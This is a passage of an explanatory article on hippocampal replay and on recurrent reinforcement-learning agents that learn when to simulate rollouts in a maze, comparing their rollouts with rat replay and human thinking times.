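# Recurrent network models of hippocampal replay and planning by rollouts

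## Replay, rollouts and networks that adapt without changing their weights

The hippocampus is a structure deep in the mammalian brain that supports memory for places and events. Some of its neurons, called place cells, each fire when the animal is in a particular place. When a rat stops to eat, rests or falls asleep, these cells also fire in fast sequences that trace paths the rat is not running at that moment. Neuroscientists call these sequences replay and disagree about its purpose. The two leading proposals are that replay stabilises memories and that it helps the animal plan. Since 2023, researchers have added a new kind of evidence by training artificial neural networks that can pause in a maze and simulate a path before moving. They have compared the simulated paths with the rats' replay sequences, and the networks' pauses with the time people spend thinking.

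### From spikes to a position

Each place cell has its own patch of floor on which it fires. Different cells have different patches, so the joint activity of a hundred or more of them reveals where the animal is, and an experimenter can read the position off the recording without looking at the rat. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, used a typical procedure. While the rat was running, they measured how fast each cell fired at every position. Then they took a short slice of the recording, counted each cell's spikes in it, and used Bayes' rule to work out how probable each position was given those counts:

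$$P(x \mid n_1,\dots,n_N) \;\propto\; \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x)^{\,n_i}\Big)\; e^{-\tau \sum_i f_i(x)}$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the usual firing rate of cell $i$ at position $x$, $n_i$ is the number of spikes it fired in the slice, and $\tau$ is the length of the slice. The formula assumes that the cells fire independently and that every position is equally likely beforehand. The product favours positions where the cells that fired have high usual rates. The exponential lowers the probability of positions where the total firing rate is usually high.

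Suppose cell A fires 20 times a second at the left end of a track and once a second at the right end, and cell B does the opposite. If A fires once in a short slice of time and B doesn't fire, the rat is 20 times as likely to be at the left end as at the right, a probability of about 95%. If only B fires in the next slice, the decoded position jumps to the right end. With hundreds of cells, the decoded position moves smoothly. Pfeiffer and Foster used 250-millisecond slices to track the rat's actual position. For replay, they used 20-millisecond slices and looked only at moments when the rat was almost still. In a replay, the decoded position travels across the arena while the rat stays where it is.

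A decoder of this kind returns a position for any spikes, even random ones, so experimenters need to test whether a decoded path could have arisen by chance. Pfeiffer and Foster required each path to have at least ten successive position estimates, each less than 20 centimetres from the last, and to cover at least 40 centimetres from start to end. Between 25% and 44% of the candidate bursts in a session passed. They then scrambled the data thousands of times to see how often a path of the same quality appeared by chance. In one test they swapped the cells' identities, and in another they shifted the patch of floor where each cell fires. Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018), in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, warn that some kinds of scrambling are too lenient because they assume that spikes are independent, which is not true of real neurons. One remedy they suggest is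 to accept only events that pass several different tests.

### Kinds of replay

Most replay occurs during sharp-wave ripples, which are brief bursts of synchronised hippocampal activity. According to Ólafsdóttir and colleagues, a replay typically lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds and covers its path about twenty times faster than the animal would. In *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, Widloski and Foster (2025) analysed recordings from three rats with a detector that did not use ripples, and found that about 20% of replays came with neither a ripple nor a burst of firing across the population. Studies that use ripples to identify replay will therefore miss some of it.

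Replays also differ in order and location. In forward replay, the cells fire in the order a running animal would pass their patches, and in reverse replay they fire in the opposite order. On a narrow track, many place cells fire only when the animal runs in one direction, so researchers can tell a reverse replay of the outward run from a forward replay of the way back. A local replay depicts places near the animal, while a remote replay depicts somewhere else. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, describes recordings by Karlsson and Frank in which rats paused in one enclosure and replayed paths through a separate one they had explored earlier. The argument about planning depends mostly on local forward replay, which starts at the animal's own position and runs outward in the direction of travel.

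Theta sequences look similar to replay but occur during movement. While a rat runs, its hippocampus shows a theta rhythm of roughly 6 to 12 cycles a second. Within each cycle, place cells fire in a short sweep from the rat's position, or just behind it, to places ahead. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, studied these sweeps in five rats on a maze of raised platforms, where the direction of the remembered goal often differed from the way the rat was moving or facing. The sweeps pointed toward the goal even when the rat was moving away from it, and did so more consistently before correct choices than before mistakes. However, sweep direction did not correlate significantly with the rat's next movement. Theta sweeps are therefore a candidate for a planning signal in the hippocampus, as replay is, but findings about one kind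 of sequence may not apply to the other.

### How replay came to look like planning

The term "replay" comes from early studies of sleep. Hippocampal cells that fired together while a rat explored did so again when it slept. Researchers thought the hippocampus stored an experience quickly and then repeated it to make the memory last. Recordings from awake animals suggested that this explanation was incomplete. In 2006 Foster and Wilson reported reverse replay, in which cells fire in the opposite order from the run, in rats that had stopped for food at the end of a track. A year later Diba and Buzsáki found mostly reverse sequences when rats arrived at the end of a track and mostly forward ones just before they set off. They proposed that rats use the forward sequences to plan the coming run.

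*Replay and compositional computation* (Kurth-Nelson, Behrens and colleagues, 2022) reviews several other experiments in which replay did not simply repeat past experience. In one, replay joined stretches of a maze that the rats had only run separately. In another, it extended into a part of a maze that the rats could see but had never entered. According to the paper, most neuroscientists now think that replay draws on an internal model of the world.

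Pfeiffer and Foster gave the planning idea its best-known support. Their arena was two metres square, with 36 identical wells in the floor. Chocolate milk appeared alternately in a random well, which the rat had to search for, and in a home well, which changed only from one day to the next. The rats reached the home well much faster and by shorter routes than the random wells, so they evidently remembered where it was. The experimenters recorded 103 to 250 cells at a time in four rats, over two days each, and found 2,028 replays lasting about a tenth of a second on average.

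When a rat was away from the home well, its replays ended there more often than at any other well, although the rats had spent more time at some of the others. The next day the bias moved to the new home well. The replays also matched the path the rat was about to take far better than the path it had just taken. This was true even in the first 19 trials of each day, when no random well repeated and every trip home therefore combined a start and a goal for the first time that day. When a rat went somewhere other than home, the replays matched that path and depicted the home well less.

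This is strong evidence that replay carries information about where the animal is going, but weaker evidence that the animal uses replay to decide where to go. A rat that has already decided to go home might replay the route as a by-product, and recordings alone cannot distinguish this from replay that guides the decision. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues object that the analysis found a match in direction but did not show that a replay predicts the exact path. The arena also had no inner walls, so the experiment did not test whether replay can represent a route around an obstacle.

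### Policy, value, world model and rollout

Whether replay counts as planning depends on the definition of planning, which the field mostly takes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward by trial and error. Jensen (2023) sets out the vocabulary in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, and a small maze can illustrate it. An agent stands at a junction. Food is three steps away along the right-hand path. The left-hand path reaches a dead end after one step, and a second step brings the agent back to the junction. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for reaching the food.

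The agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which it picks each available action in its present state. Say that at the junction it turns left half the time and right half the time. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. Turning right brings 10 − 3 = 7. Turning left costs 2 and puts the agent back where it was, so it is worth $V - 2$, where $V$ is the value of the junction. That gives

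$$V = \tfrac12 \cdot 7 + \tfrac12\,(V - 2), \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = 5.$$

Turning right is worth 7 and turning left is worth 3. An agent that has learned these values should always turn right, which raises the value of the junction to 7.

A model-free agent stores such numbers and acts on them. It chooses quickly, but if someone moves the food into the dead end, the numbers become wrong and the agent has to correct them by walking around. A model-based agent also has a world model, which predicts what would follow from an action. Once it learns that the food has moved, it can work out the better turn without taking a step. This takes computation at the moment of choice. With four possible moves at every point, an agent looking eight steps ahead has 65,536 sequences to consider, and each further step multiplies that number by four.

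Sampling is one way to avoid this problem. A rollout is a sequence of imagined actions and predicted states that the agent generates without moving. The agent draws an action from its policy, the world model predicts the next state, and the process repeats from there. In the original maze, one rollout might go left into the dead end, back, and then right to the food. Another might turn right at the start, and comparing the two favours the right turn.

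An agent can run simulations just before it acts, to choose its next move, or during rest, to correct its stored values so that later choices are both quick and good. Jensen describes the second use as Dyna, an algorithm from 1991, and notes a prominent theory that hippocampal replay serves the same purpose. A replay could be a rollout in either case, so evidence that replay draws on a world model does not establish what the animal uses replay for.

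### Learning in activity instead of weights

A recurrent network is an artificial neural network whose units feed their activity back to one another. Training sets the strengths of the connections, which are the network's weights. The momentary activity of the units is the hidden state, and it carries information from one step to the next. At step $k$ the network combines its new input $x_k$ with the previous hidden state and computes an output $y_k$ from the result:

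$$h_k = \phi_\theta(x_k, h_{k-1}), \qquad y_k = \zeta_\theta(h_k)$$

Because the calculation uses $h_{k-1}$, the same input can lead to different outputs depending on what came before, with no change in the weights $\theta$.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, used this property to build networks that learn through their activity. In meta-reinforcement learning, as the method is called, an ordinary algorithm slowly adjusts the weights over many related tasks. Within each task, the hidden state accumulates the results of recent actions and shifts the policy accordingly. This faster process is itself a learning algorithm, which emerges from training rather than being programmed.

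In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) trained a network on a series of gambling problems with two levers. Each lever paid out with its own hidden probability, which changed from one problem to the next. The network received its last action and last reward as input. After its weights were frozen, the network still tried both levers on new problems and settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms for the task.

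They proposed that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, works this way, forming the recurrent network together with the deeper structures it connects to. In their account, dopamine signals the gap between expected and received reward and slowly trains the weights, while the network learns quickly through changes in its activity. To test the idea, they gave simulated networks tasks from older experiments. One came from the psychologist Harry Harlow, whose monkeys had to find out which of two unfamiliar objects hid food, with a new pair every six trials. After practice, the monkeys needed only one trial to learn each new pair, and so did the trained networks with their weights frozen. However, only 14 of 50 networks reached top performance, and the published learning curves average over those 14.

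Another of their tasks bears on planning. The player picks one of two actions. Each action usually leads to its own second stage but occasionally leads to the other action's, and the second stage may then give a reward. If a rare transition leads to a reward, a model-free learner repeats its action, while a learner that takes the task's structure into account switches to the other action, which leads to the rewarded stage more often. The network behaved like the second learner, although it was trained with a model-free algorithm and had no built-in world model or way to run rollouts. Choices that look model-based are therefore poor evidence that an animal used simulation to make them.

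Experiments on mice in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* support the division into slow and fast learning. The mice needed synaptic plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, to improve over many sessions at a task with shifting rewards, but once expert, they could learn from trial to trial without it.

These networks are limited as models of planning because they do the same amount of computation at a difficult junction as in a straight corridor. After each input, the hidden state updates once, the network outputs a policy, and the agent acts. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, point out that such an agent's thinking time is zero everywhere. In people, thinking time is the response time minus the estimated delay for seeing and pressing. People who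 already know the walls and the goal still pause, and for longer in some places than in others. Extra processing might help a network too, even without new information, but the standard design has no way to delay a move. Jensen and colleagues added a way by letting the agent use a moment for a rollout instead of a step.

### The question and four answers

The trained agent's rollouts resemble rat replay, partly because the designers made them paths through space. Existing data leave room for disagreement about what this resemblance implies about replay. The review *Planning in the brain* finds that neural recordings and behaviour across species fit planning that is focused, limited in depth and serial. Rollouts fit that description, but the review also concludes that the data can't settle more detailed questions about the algorithm.

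Four answers are in play:

- Replay guides the next choice: the animal simulates a path, and the result changes what it does next.
- Replay prepares later behaviour, by preserving memories or by training the brain's stored values and models, a view toward which the review *The hippocampus as a generative model* leans.
- Replay-like sequences need no planner, because a network that has only learned to keep track of position can produce them from internal noise.
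- Planning needs no replay, because a network can settle on a whole route at once without stepping through it.

Some of these answers are compatible. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues suggest that replay supports decisions while an animal is busy with a task and consolidates memories when it is idle. If so, the same rat could use replay to choose a turn at a junction and, if it lingered there, to strengthen a memory of somewhere else.

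## How a recurrent agent learns when to simulate, and what its rollouts do

At each update, Jensen and colleagues' agent can either move to a neighbouring square or run a rollout. The researchers fixed what a rollout consists of, but the agent had to learn from reward when to run one and how to use the result. After training, the researchers could block its rollouts, falsify the results or force extra ones to measure directly what rollouts do for the agent.

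Jensen and colleagues cite two earlier machine-learning agents that could also think instead of acting, both from 2017, one by Hamrick and colleagues and one by Pascanu and colleagues. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) applies a similar approach to harder games. Its agent typically takes 19 steps in a learned world model before every real move. It solved 94.5% of levels in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, while the same learning algorithm without the world model solved 56.7%. The agent learns which actions to simulate, but it simulates for the same number of steps before every move. It therefore never has to learn when a simulation is worth the delay, which is the main thing the maze agent learns.

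### A maze that changes every twenty seconds

The maze is a four-by-four grid of squares whose edges wrap around, so an agent that walks off the right side reappears on the left. A program starts with a wall between every pair of neighbouring squares, then moves through the grid at random and removes a wall each time it enters a new square. This guarantees a route between any two squares. The program then removes three more walls at random, leaving 14 of the original 32. This gives some pairs of squares several routes between them, so the agent has more real choices.

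One square, the goal, holds a hidden reward. An episode lasts 20 seconds of simulated time, and the agent spends the first part searching for the goal. When the agent reaches it, it collects the reward and the program moves the agent to a random square, from which it can return to the goal for more. The walls and the goal stay the same until the episode ends, and then both change.

The agent receives the positions of all the walls from the start. Once it has found the goal, it has enough information to work out the shortest way back from any square, so a rollout can add only computation.

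Jensen and colleagues estimated that the program can produce about 273 million combinations of walls and goal. The agent trained on 8 million episodes, about 3% of that number, so nearly every maze in the later tests was new to it and memorising routes would not have been enough.

### The network and its training

The agent's core is a recurrent network of 100 gated recurrent units. These units have learned gates that control how much of their previous activity they keep at each update. Gates make it easier for a network to retain information, such as the location of the goal, over many steps.

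At each update the network receives the agent's location, its last action, its last reward, the wall positions and the time since the episode began. It uses its hidden state to compute a policy over five options: up, down, left, right and rollout. It also estimates the value of the current state. A small additional network, the agent's world model, takes the hidden state and a chosen action and outputs one set of probabilities for the square the agent will occupy next and another for the square that holds the goal.

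The aim of training is to maximise the expected total reward in an episode,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k\Big],$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at update $k$, $K$ is the number of updates in the episode and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The training algorithm is a policy gradient. It makes an action more probable if the agent went on to collect more reward than the network had predicted, and less probable if it collected less. If $R_k$ is the reward from update $k$ to the end of the episode and $V_k$ is the value the network predicted, each action $a_k$ changes the weights in the direction

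$$(R_k - V_k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k)$ is the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability of the action fastest. The bracket determines whether the weights move along that direction or against it, and how far.

Three auxiliary terms shape the same weights:

- The value term penalises the squared difference between $V_k$ and $R_k$. It has a weight of 0.05.
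- The entropy term rewards the network for spreading probability over several actions, so that it keeps trying alternatives. Its weight is also 0.05.
- The world-model term penalises wrong predictions of the next square and of the goal. It has a weight of 0.5.

The policy gradient treats a rollout like any other action. If the agent runs a rollout at a certain kind of junction and then does better than predicted, rollouts become more likely at such junctions. An episode has a fixed length, so every rollout leaves less time to collect rewards, and the designers didn't need a separate penalty for excessive thinking. In the paper's January 2023 preprint, Jensen and colleagues explain that they left out any penalty for energy use because they would have had to choose how to weigh energy against time.

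However, the training algorithm treats the simulated steps as part of the environment and passes no gradient through them, so it never directly trains the network to simulate informative paths. The rollouts follow the network's current policy, which developed for acting in the maze. The network can still learn how to respond to a rollout's result, because training also changes the weights that bring the result into the network.

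The 8 million training episodes add up to about five years of simulated time. Jensen and colleagues trained five agents independently and then froze the weights. The program resets the hidden state at the start of each episode, so an agent carries nothing over from one maze to the next. In most tests the agents took their most probable action instead of drawing one at random, which worked slightly better. In new mazes, all five searched efficiently and, after finding the goal once, returned to it by nearly the shortest route.

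### One rollout, step by step

When the agent selects the rollout option, the following happens:

1. The agent takes the square that its world model rates as the most likely goal. This square remains the imagined goal for the whole rollout.
2. It copies its location and hidden state. The simulation changes only the copies.
3. It draws a move from its policy, leaving out the rollout option, so that a rollout can't start another rollout.
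4. The world model predicts where the move would lead, and the agent takes the most likely square.
5. A function that the designers supplied assembles the input the agent would receive on that square.
6. The recurrent network processes this input. The result is a new simulated hidden state and, from it, a policy for the next move.
7. Steps 3 to 6 repeat until the simulated location matches the imagined goal or the agent has simulated eight moves.

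Suppose the goal is two squares to the right and one up, with no walls in between. One rollout might sample the moves right, right, up and stop at the goal after three moves. Another might start to the left, enter a dead end and use all eight moves without reaching the goal.

The agent then discards both copies. It is still on the same square, with the hidden state it had before the rollout. At its next update, it receives the usual input plus the sequence of simulated moves and a success flag, which is 1 if the rollout reached the imagined goal and 0 otherwise. The rollout can affect the next real move only through these two additional inputs.

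Jensen and colleagues considered feeding back the sequence of squares instead of the sequence of moves, but a square takes sixteen numbers to encode this way and a move takes only four. They also tried adding a learned value estimate to the feedback. The agent relied mostly on the success flag, so they dropped the estimate, though they expect it to help in tasks with several rewards of different sizes.

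The preprint compares the recurrent network to the prefrontal cortex, as in the earlier model by Wang and Kurth-Nelson, and the world model to the hippocampal formation. A rollout is then an exchange between the two that would appear in recordings as replay. However, the agent has no place cells, and the preprint describes the rollout as an abstract simulation whose neural dynamics are not modeled. The content also differs because replay represents places, while the agent's feedback consists of moves. The preprint suggests that the brain could convert one into the other, but the model has no mechanism for this.

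The agent uses the same procedure before it has found the goal, when the imagined goal is only a guess. The guess is poor at first but improves as the agent visits more squares without finding the reward, because fewer candidates remain. The agents ran more rollouts late in the search than early on, which makes sense because simulating a route to the wrong square is of little use.

### What a rollout costs

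A move takes 400 milliseconds and a rollout takes 120, regardless of how many moves the rollout simulates. An agent that never runs a rollout can make 50 moves in a 20-second episode. After training, about 30% of the agents' updates were rollouts. At that rate, an episode holds about 19 rollouts and 44 moves, roughly six fewer moves than without rollouts.

Let $N$ be the expected number of moves to the goal if the agent sets off at once, and $N'$ the expected number after one rollout. The rollout saves time if

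$$120 + 400\,N' < 400\,N, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad N - N' > 0.3.$$

A rollout therefore has to save more than 0.3 of a move on average. Whether it does depends on the distance to the goal, as two invented examples show.

Suppose the agent is far from the goal and the shortest route takes five moves. Under its current policy, the agent has a 50% chance of taking a wrong turn that adds two moves, one into a dead end and one back out. The expected journey is 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 moves, or 2,400 milliseconds. If one rollout lowers the chance of the wrong turn to 20%, the expected journey falls to 5.4 moves, or 2,160 milliseconds. Adding 120 milliseconds for the rollout gives 2,280, so the agent saves 120 milliseconds overall. If a second rollout lowered the chance from 20% to 10%, it would save only 0.2 of a move, or 80 milliseconds, which is less than the 120 it takes to run, so the agent should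 move after one rollout.

Now suppose the agent is near the goal, two moves away, with a 5% chance of making the same kind of mistake. The expected journey is 2.1 moves, or 840 milliseconds. Even a rollout that removed all risk of error would save only 40 milliseconds and take 120, so the agent should move at once.

Training makes rollouts more likely in situations where they have tended to help, without the agent doing this calculation itself. Consistent with the calculation, Jensen and colleagues found that trained agents ran more rollouts when the goal was far away and at the beginning of a trip, and often moved without any rollout when the goal was near.

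The durations came from design decisions. According to the preprint, Jensen and colleagues set a rollout to take 0.3 times as long as a move because the agent then used rollouts regularly, and they chose 50 moves per episode to make training easier. They then made the human version of the task 20 seconds long so that people would make about as many moves. This gives 400 milliseconds per move and 120 milliseconds per rollout. They chose these values before analysing any human behaviour, so the values were not tuned to match it. The 120 milliseconds is close to the duration of a real replay, but the model did not predict it. The 30% frequency is not a prediction about animals either, since a different rollout duration would probably have led to a different frequency.

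Making every rollout take the same amount of time, regardless of its length, is a simplification. The team justifies this in the preprint by arguing that the agent can't know in advance how long a rollout will be, and compares it to a brain in which each sharp-wave ripple contains one path. For the published version, the team also trained agents whose rollouts took 24 milliseconds per simulated move, or up to 192 milliseconds for a full rollout. The main results held for these agents too.

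### Tests on the trained agent

An agent that pauses before a good choice might have chosen just as well without pausing. In an artificial agent, an experimenter can test this by changing only the pause.

Jensen and colleagues began by putting each agent in 1,000 mazes and letting it find the goal. Once the program had moved the agent to a new square, they forced it to run a set number of rollouts, blocked any more, and counted its moves back to the goal. The more rollouts the agent ran, the fewer moves it needed. The improvement continued up to at least 15 rollouts, although the agents rarely ran more than a few in a row on their own. With more rollouts, the policy also put more of its probability on fewer of the possible next moves.

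This test shows that further rollouts kept helping, but it counted only moves, not the time spent on rollouts. Fifteen rollouts take 1.8 seconds, enough time for four and a half moves, so the agents were right to stop much earlier.

Rollouts might have improved the agent's performance only by adding processing, since each one gives the recurrent network another update on the same problem. To test this, the team set the rollout feedback to zero while the recurrent updates continued as usual. The improvement was much smaller, so most of the benefit came from feedback about which moves the agent had simulated and whether they reached the goal. Only the published paper rules out extra processing as the main explanation, because the preprint did not include this control.

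Jensen and colleagues ran two other tests of whether rollouts are worth the time they take in normal operation. According to the preprint, undisturbed agents collected an average of 7.54 rewards per episode. When the researchers blocked all rollouts, so that the agents could spend the whole episode moving, the average fell to 6.54. When they instead let each agent run its usual number of rollouts in each maze, but at random moments, the average was 6.75. Randomly timed rollouts thus recovered only about a fifth of the loss. The rest of the benefit depended on running rollouts at the right time, which the agents had to learn.

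The comparison blocks rollouts in a network that was trained with them. A network trained without them might have learned a better policy for acting immediately, because all of its training would have gone into that. The loss of one reward per episode therefore measures how much these agents rely on rollouts, rather than how much better a network can become by having them.

The most informative test measured the effect of a single rollout. Jensen and colleagues stopped each agent at one moment and drew rollouts repeatedly until they had one that succeeded and one that failed, both from the same maze, square and hidden state. They then fed each result back to the agent separately and checked how it changed the probability that the agent would make the first move simulated in that rollout. Comparing successful and unsuccessful rollouts across ordinary episodes would be misleading, because an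 agent with a good policy produces more successful rollouts and also moves well afterwards.

That move became more probable after a successful rollout and less probable after an unsuccessful one. Since everything before the rollout was identical, the rollout's result must have caused the difference. The agent had learned to combine the path with the outcome rather than simply repeat whatever it had just simulated. The test excluded cases in which 100 draws did not produce both outcomes, so it doesn't cover situations in which the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

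In the preprint, the agent was also 10 percentage points more likely to run another rollout after a failed rollout than after a successful one. It had thus learned a rough way of deciding when to stop simulating.

A rollout counts as successful here if it reaches the imagined goal according to the agent's own world model. This classification was nearly always correct in these mazes, because during training the world model became almost perfect at predicting the next square, and the goal's location once the agent had found it. The tests therefore show how rollouts work when the simulation is accurate, but not whether the agent could learn to rely less on a poor one.

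### How a rollout changes the policy

Rollouts improve the policy even though the weights no longer change. Jensen and colleagues propose that the network has learned to apply something like a policy gradient to its own hidden state:

$$\Delta h \;\propto\; (R_{\hat\tau} - b)\,\nabla_h \log P(\hat\tau)$$

Here $\hat\tau$ is the simulated sequence of moves, $P(\hat\tau)$ is its probability under the current policy, and $R_{\hat\tau}$ is the reward the agent would expect from following it. The baseline $b$ represents how well a typical rollout turns out. The gradient $\nabla_h \log P(\hat\tau)$ is the direction of change in the hidden state that makes the sequence more probable. The hidden state moves in that direction if the rollout is better than the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it is worse.

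A short derivation shows why such a change should help. The expected reward is the sum over all possible paths $\tau$ of each path's probability times its reward. Because $\nabla_h P = P\,\nabla_h \log P$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_h \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,R_\tau \;=\; \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,R_\tau\,\nabla_h \log P(\tau).$$

The right-hand side is an average over paths drawn from the policy. A rollout is one such path, so it gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the direction that increases expected reward. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the path can make the estimate less noisy, and it leaves the average unchanged because the probabilities always sum to one.

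An invented example with a single choice shows the formula at work. Let the hidden state be one number $h$, and let the probability of turning right be $1/(1+e^{-h})$. At $h = 0$ the agent turns right half the time. Turning right leads to the goal, so its reward is 1, and turning left has a reward of 0. The baseline is ½. At $h = 0$ the gradient of the log-probability is +½ for right and −½ for left. A rollout to the right then gives

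$$(1 - \tfrac12)\times \tfrac12 = +\tfrac14,$$

and a rollout to the left gives

$$(0 - \tfrac12)\times(-\tfrac12) = +\tfrac14.$$

Successful and failed simulations both raise $h$, so the agent learns to turn right from either. With a step size of 4, a single rollout of either kind moves $h$ to 1 and raises the probability of turning right from 50% to 73%. The agent samples its next rollout from this improved policy, so that rollout is more likely to succeed.

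To test whether the trained network behaves this way, the team compared the changes in its hidden state with those the formula implies. They didn't know what baseline the network used, if any, so they looked at how the change in hidden state varied with the rollout's reward, since the baseline drops out of that derivative. According to the formula, the derivative should point in the direction of $\nabla_h \log P(\hat\tau)$.

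To measure a rollout's reward, they used regression to find the combination of feedback inputs that best predicted how soon the agent would reach the goal, and took the strength of that combination as the reward. The success flag alone would not reflect that a short route is better than a long one.

The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It covered only the three dimensions of the hidden state that affect the probabilities of the four moves. In the preprint, Jensen and colleagues report an average of 0.39 for the first simulated move. When they altered the feedback to specify a different first move from the one simulated, the average was −0.11. The alignment therefore depends on the content of the feedback. The feedback also affected the second move of the simulated path in the way the formula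 implies.

A cosine of 0.39 corresponds to an angle of about 67 degrees, so the network follows the formula only loosely on a single rollout. When the team averaged over all rollouts that began with the same move, the two directions lined up closely. This supports the claim that the network approximates a policy gradient on average, at least within the small part of the hidden state they examined.

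The baseline provides an independent check. The team trained networks with rollouts of up to 4, 8 or 12 moves. A longer rollout has more chances to reach the goal, so success is less surprising and the baseline should be higher. Successful rollouts should then change the policy less, and failed ones more. The networks with longer rollouts tended to show this pattern.

A series of rollouts could also help if the agent remembered several simulated sequences and chose the best. Jensen and colleagues expect that step-by-step changes to the hidden state account for most of the benefit, but they did not test whether the agent can remember earlier sequences. In either case, the improvement ends with the episode, whereas a Dyna agent retains improvements in its stored values.

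### Why smaller and less trained networks simulate more

A rollout adds no information about the maze, so a perfect network would compute the best move from the walls, the goal and its own location in a single update, without a rollout. The agents run rollouts because their policy for acting immediately is imperfect, and there are two possible reasons why it is imperfect.

Rollouts may help partly because the network has limited capacity. Networks with 60 units ran more rollouts than networks with 100, even when both collected the same reward. A small network may be unable to work out a long route in one update. A rollout gives it more time, because it can use the same units up to eight times in a row, handling one move at a time, and then receive a summary of the result as feedback.

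The networks' use of rollouts also changed over training. Before training, they ran rollouts at about the chance rate. They first learned to avoid them, which makes sense because a rollout through an inaccurate world model takes time and returns useless feedback. As the world model improved and the networks learned to use the feedback, rollouts rose above chance. They later became less frequent again because the policy had improved and there was less for rollouts to correct.

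Jensen and colleagues explain in the preprint that an infinitely large network with unlimited training would run no rollouts. A very small one would also gain little from them, because it could not learn to use the results. Between these extremes, they found substantial use of rollouts in networks of 40 to 140 units. They did not train larger ones because of the computation required. They also note that their networks might have needed far fewer rollouts in a simpler maze. The agent's reliance on simulation was therefore found in networks of moderate size on a task that is hard for them, and it need not hold for recurrent networks in general.

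Jensen and colleagues suspect that animals plan in large part because learning the right immediate response to every situation would take far more practice than they get. Their agent doesn't illustrate this well, since it needed millions of episodes to learn the task, while people could do it after reading instructions. They suggest that people already have a general ability to plan from earlier tasks and only have to learn a model of the new maze. The agent had to learn both the structure of the mazes and how to use rollouts from scratch.

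### What the designers built in and what the agent learned

The designers gave the agent's rollouts the form of local forward replay. The agent can't simulate a path that starts away from its current location, work backwards from the goal or deliberately explore an alternative that its policy rarely chooses. Earlier rollouts influence later ones only by changing the policy. The designers considered letting the agent set the length of each rollout, which they think would be closer to how people plan, but kept a fixed limit because it made training easier.

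The learned features of the agent's behavior are those that could have been different after training. The agent might have ignored the rollout option, used it at random or copied every simulated move regardless of the outcome.

| Feature | Built in by the designers | Learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Form of a rollout | A path forward from the agent's own square, with moves drawn from its own policy | The policy, and the world model's predictions of the next square |
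| Stopping rule | Stop at the imagined goal or after eight moves | Which square to treat as the goal |
| Feedback | The sequence of simulated moves and a success flag | How to use them: follow the first move more often after success and less often after failure |
| Time cost | 120 milliseconds for a rollout, 400 for a move | When a rollout is worth that cost |
| Frequency | The option to run a rollout in place of a move | About 30% of updates, with more rollouts far from the goal and after a failed rollout |

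## The case that replay is planning: human thinking times and rat replay

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar gave the agent's rollouts the form of replay, so their case that replay is planning has to depend on what the agent learned. They compared the timing of its rollouts with the pauses people make in the same kind of maze, and the effects of its rollouts with recordings from rats. They trained the agent without any human or animal data. If people pause where the agent simulates, and rats act on their replays as the agent acts on its rollouts, the reason may be that all of them have found a similar way to balance thinking against moving.

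### Separating thinking from seeing and pressing

The team recruited 100 people online and excluded six whose average response took longer than 690 milliseconds even when the screen showed them where to go. The other 94 played 40 episodes of the agent's task by pressing keys. They earned a small bonus for each trip they completed, so pausing for a long time cost them money. Like the agents, they returned to the goal by short routes after finding it once.

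The team estimated the delay for seeing and pressing from separate guided episodes, in which participants only had to follow the best path shown on the screen. For each person, they fitted a distribution to the response times in these episodes. They fitted a separate distribution for the first move after a jump to a new square, because people then also have to find their new position.

In ordinary episodes, the response time $t_r$ is the sum of the delay $t_d$ and the thinking time $t_t$. If every thinking time between 0 and 7 seconds is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is the response time minus the average of all delays short enough to fit into it:

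$$\hat t_t = t_r - \mathbb{E}[\,t_d \mid t_d < t_r\,]$$

Suppose a person's delay is equally likely to be 200, 300 or 400 milliseconds. If they respond after 700 milliseconds, all three delays are possible and their average is 300, so the estimated thinking time is 400 milliseconds. If they respond after 350 milliseconds, only the delays of 200 and 300 are possible. Their average is 250, so the estimated thinking time is 100 milliseconds.

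The method tends to overestimate thinking time. If the same person has a delay of 400 milliseconds and doesn't think, the estimate is still at least 100 milliseconds. This matters little for comparisons between situations. Simpler methods, such as subtracting a fixed delay for each person, gave similar results.

The estimate of thinking time includes time spent tracing a route across the screen by eye, because people in the guided episodes didn't have to look at the walls. Jensen and colleagues use "thinking" for any internal process that guides a decision, whether or not the person is aware of it. A long thinking time is therefore a sign of extra processing, but not necessarily of a path simulated step by step.

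Long pauses could also be lapses of attention. In Jensen and colleagues' preprint, participants who responded more slowly chose a larger share of moves that lay on a shortest route (r = 0.41), which suggests they used the time. Faster participants still collected more rewards, so the better moves did not make up for the slower pace. The correlation compares different people, and careful people may be both slow and accurate, so it doesn't show that a longer pause improves a particular move. The forced rollouts did show this for the agent.

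### Where people pause and where the agent simulates

People thought longest before the first move of a trip, and they thought longer when the goal was far away. The agents performed more rollouts in the same situations. With each rollout set to take 120 milliseconds, the agents paused about 50 milliseconds less on average than people did. Jensen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including that the agents started with a better policy and that the time assigned to each rollout was wrong. Because the researchers chose that time, matching averages would have meant little anyway. It is more informative to compare whether people and agents hesitate over the same moves.

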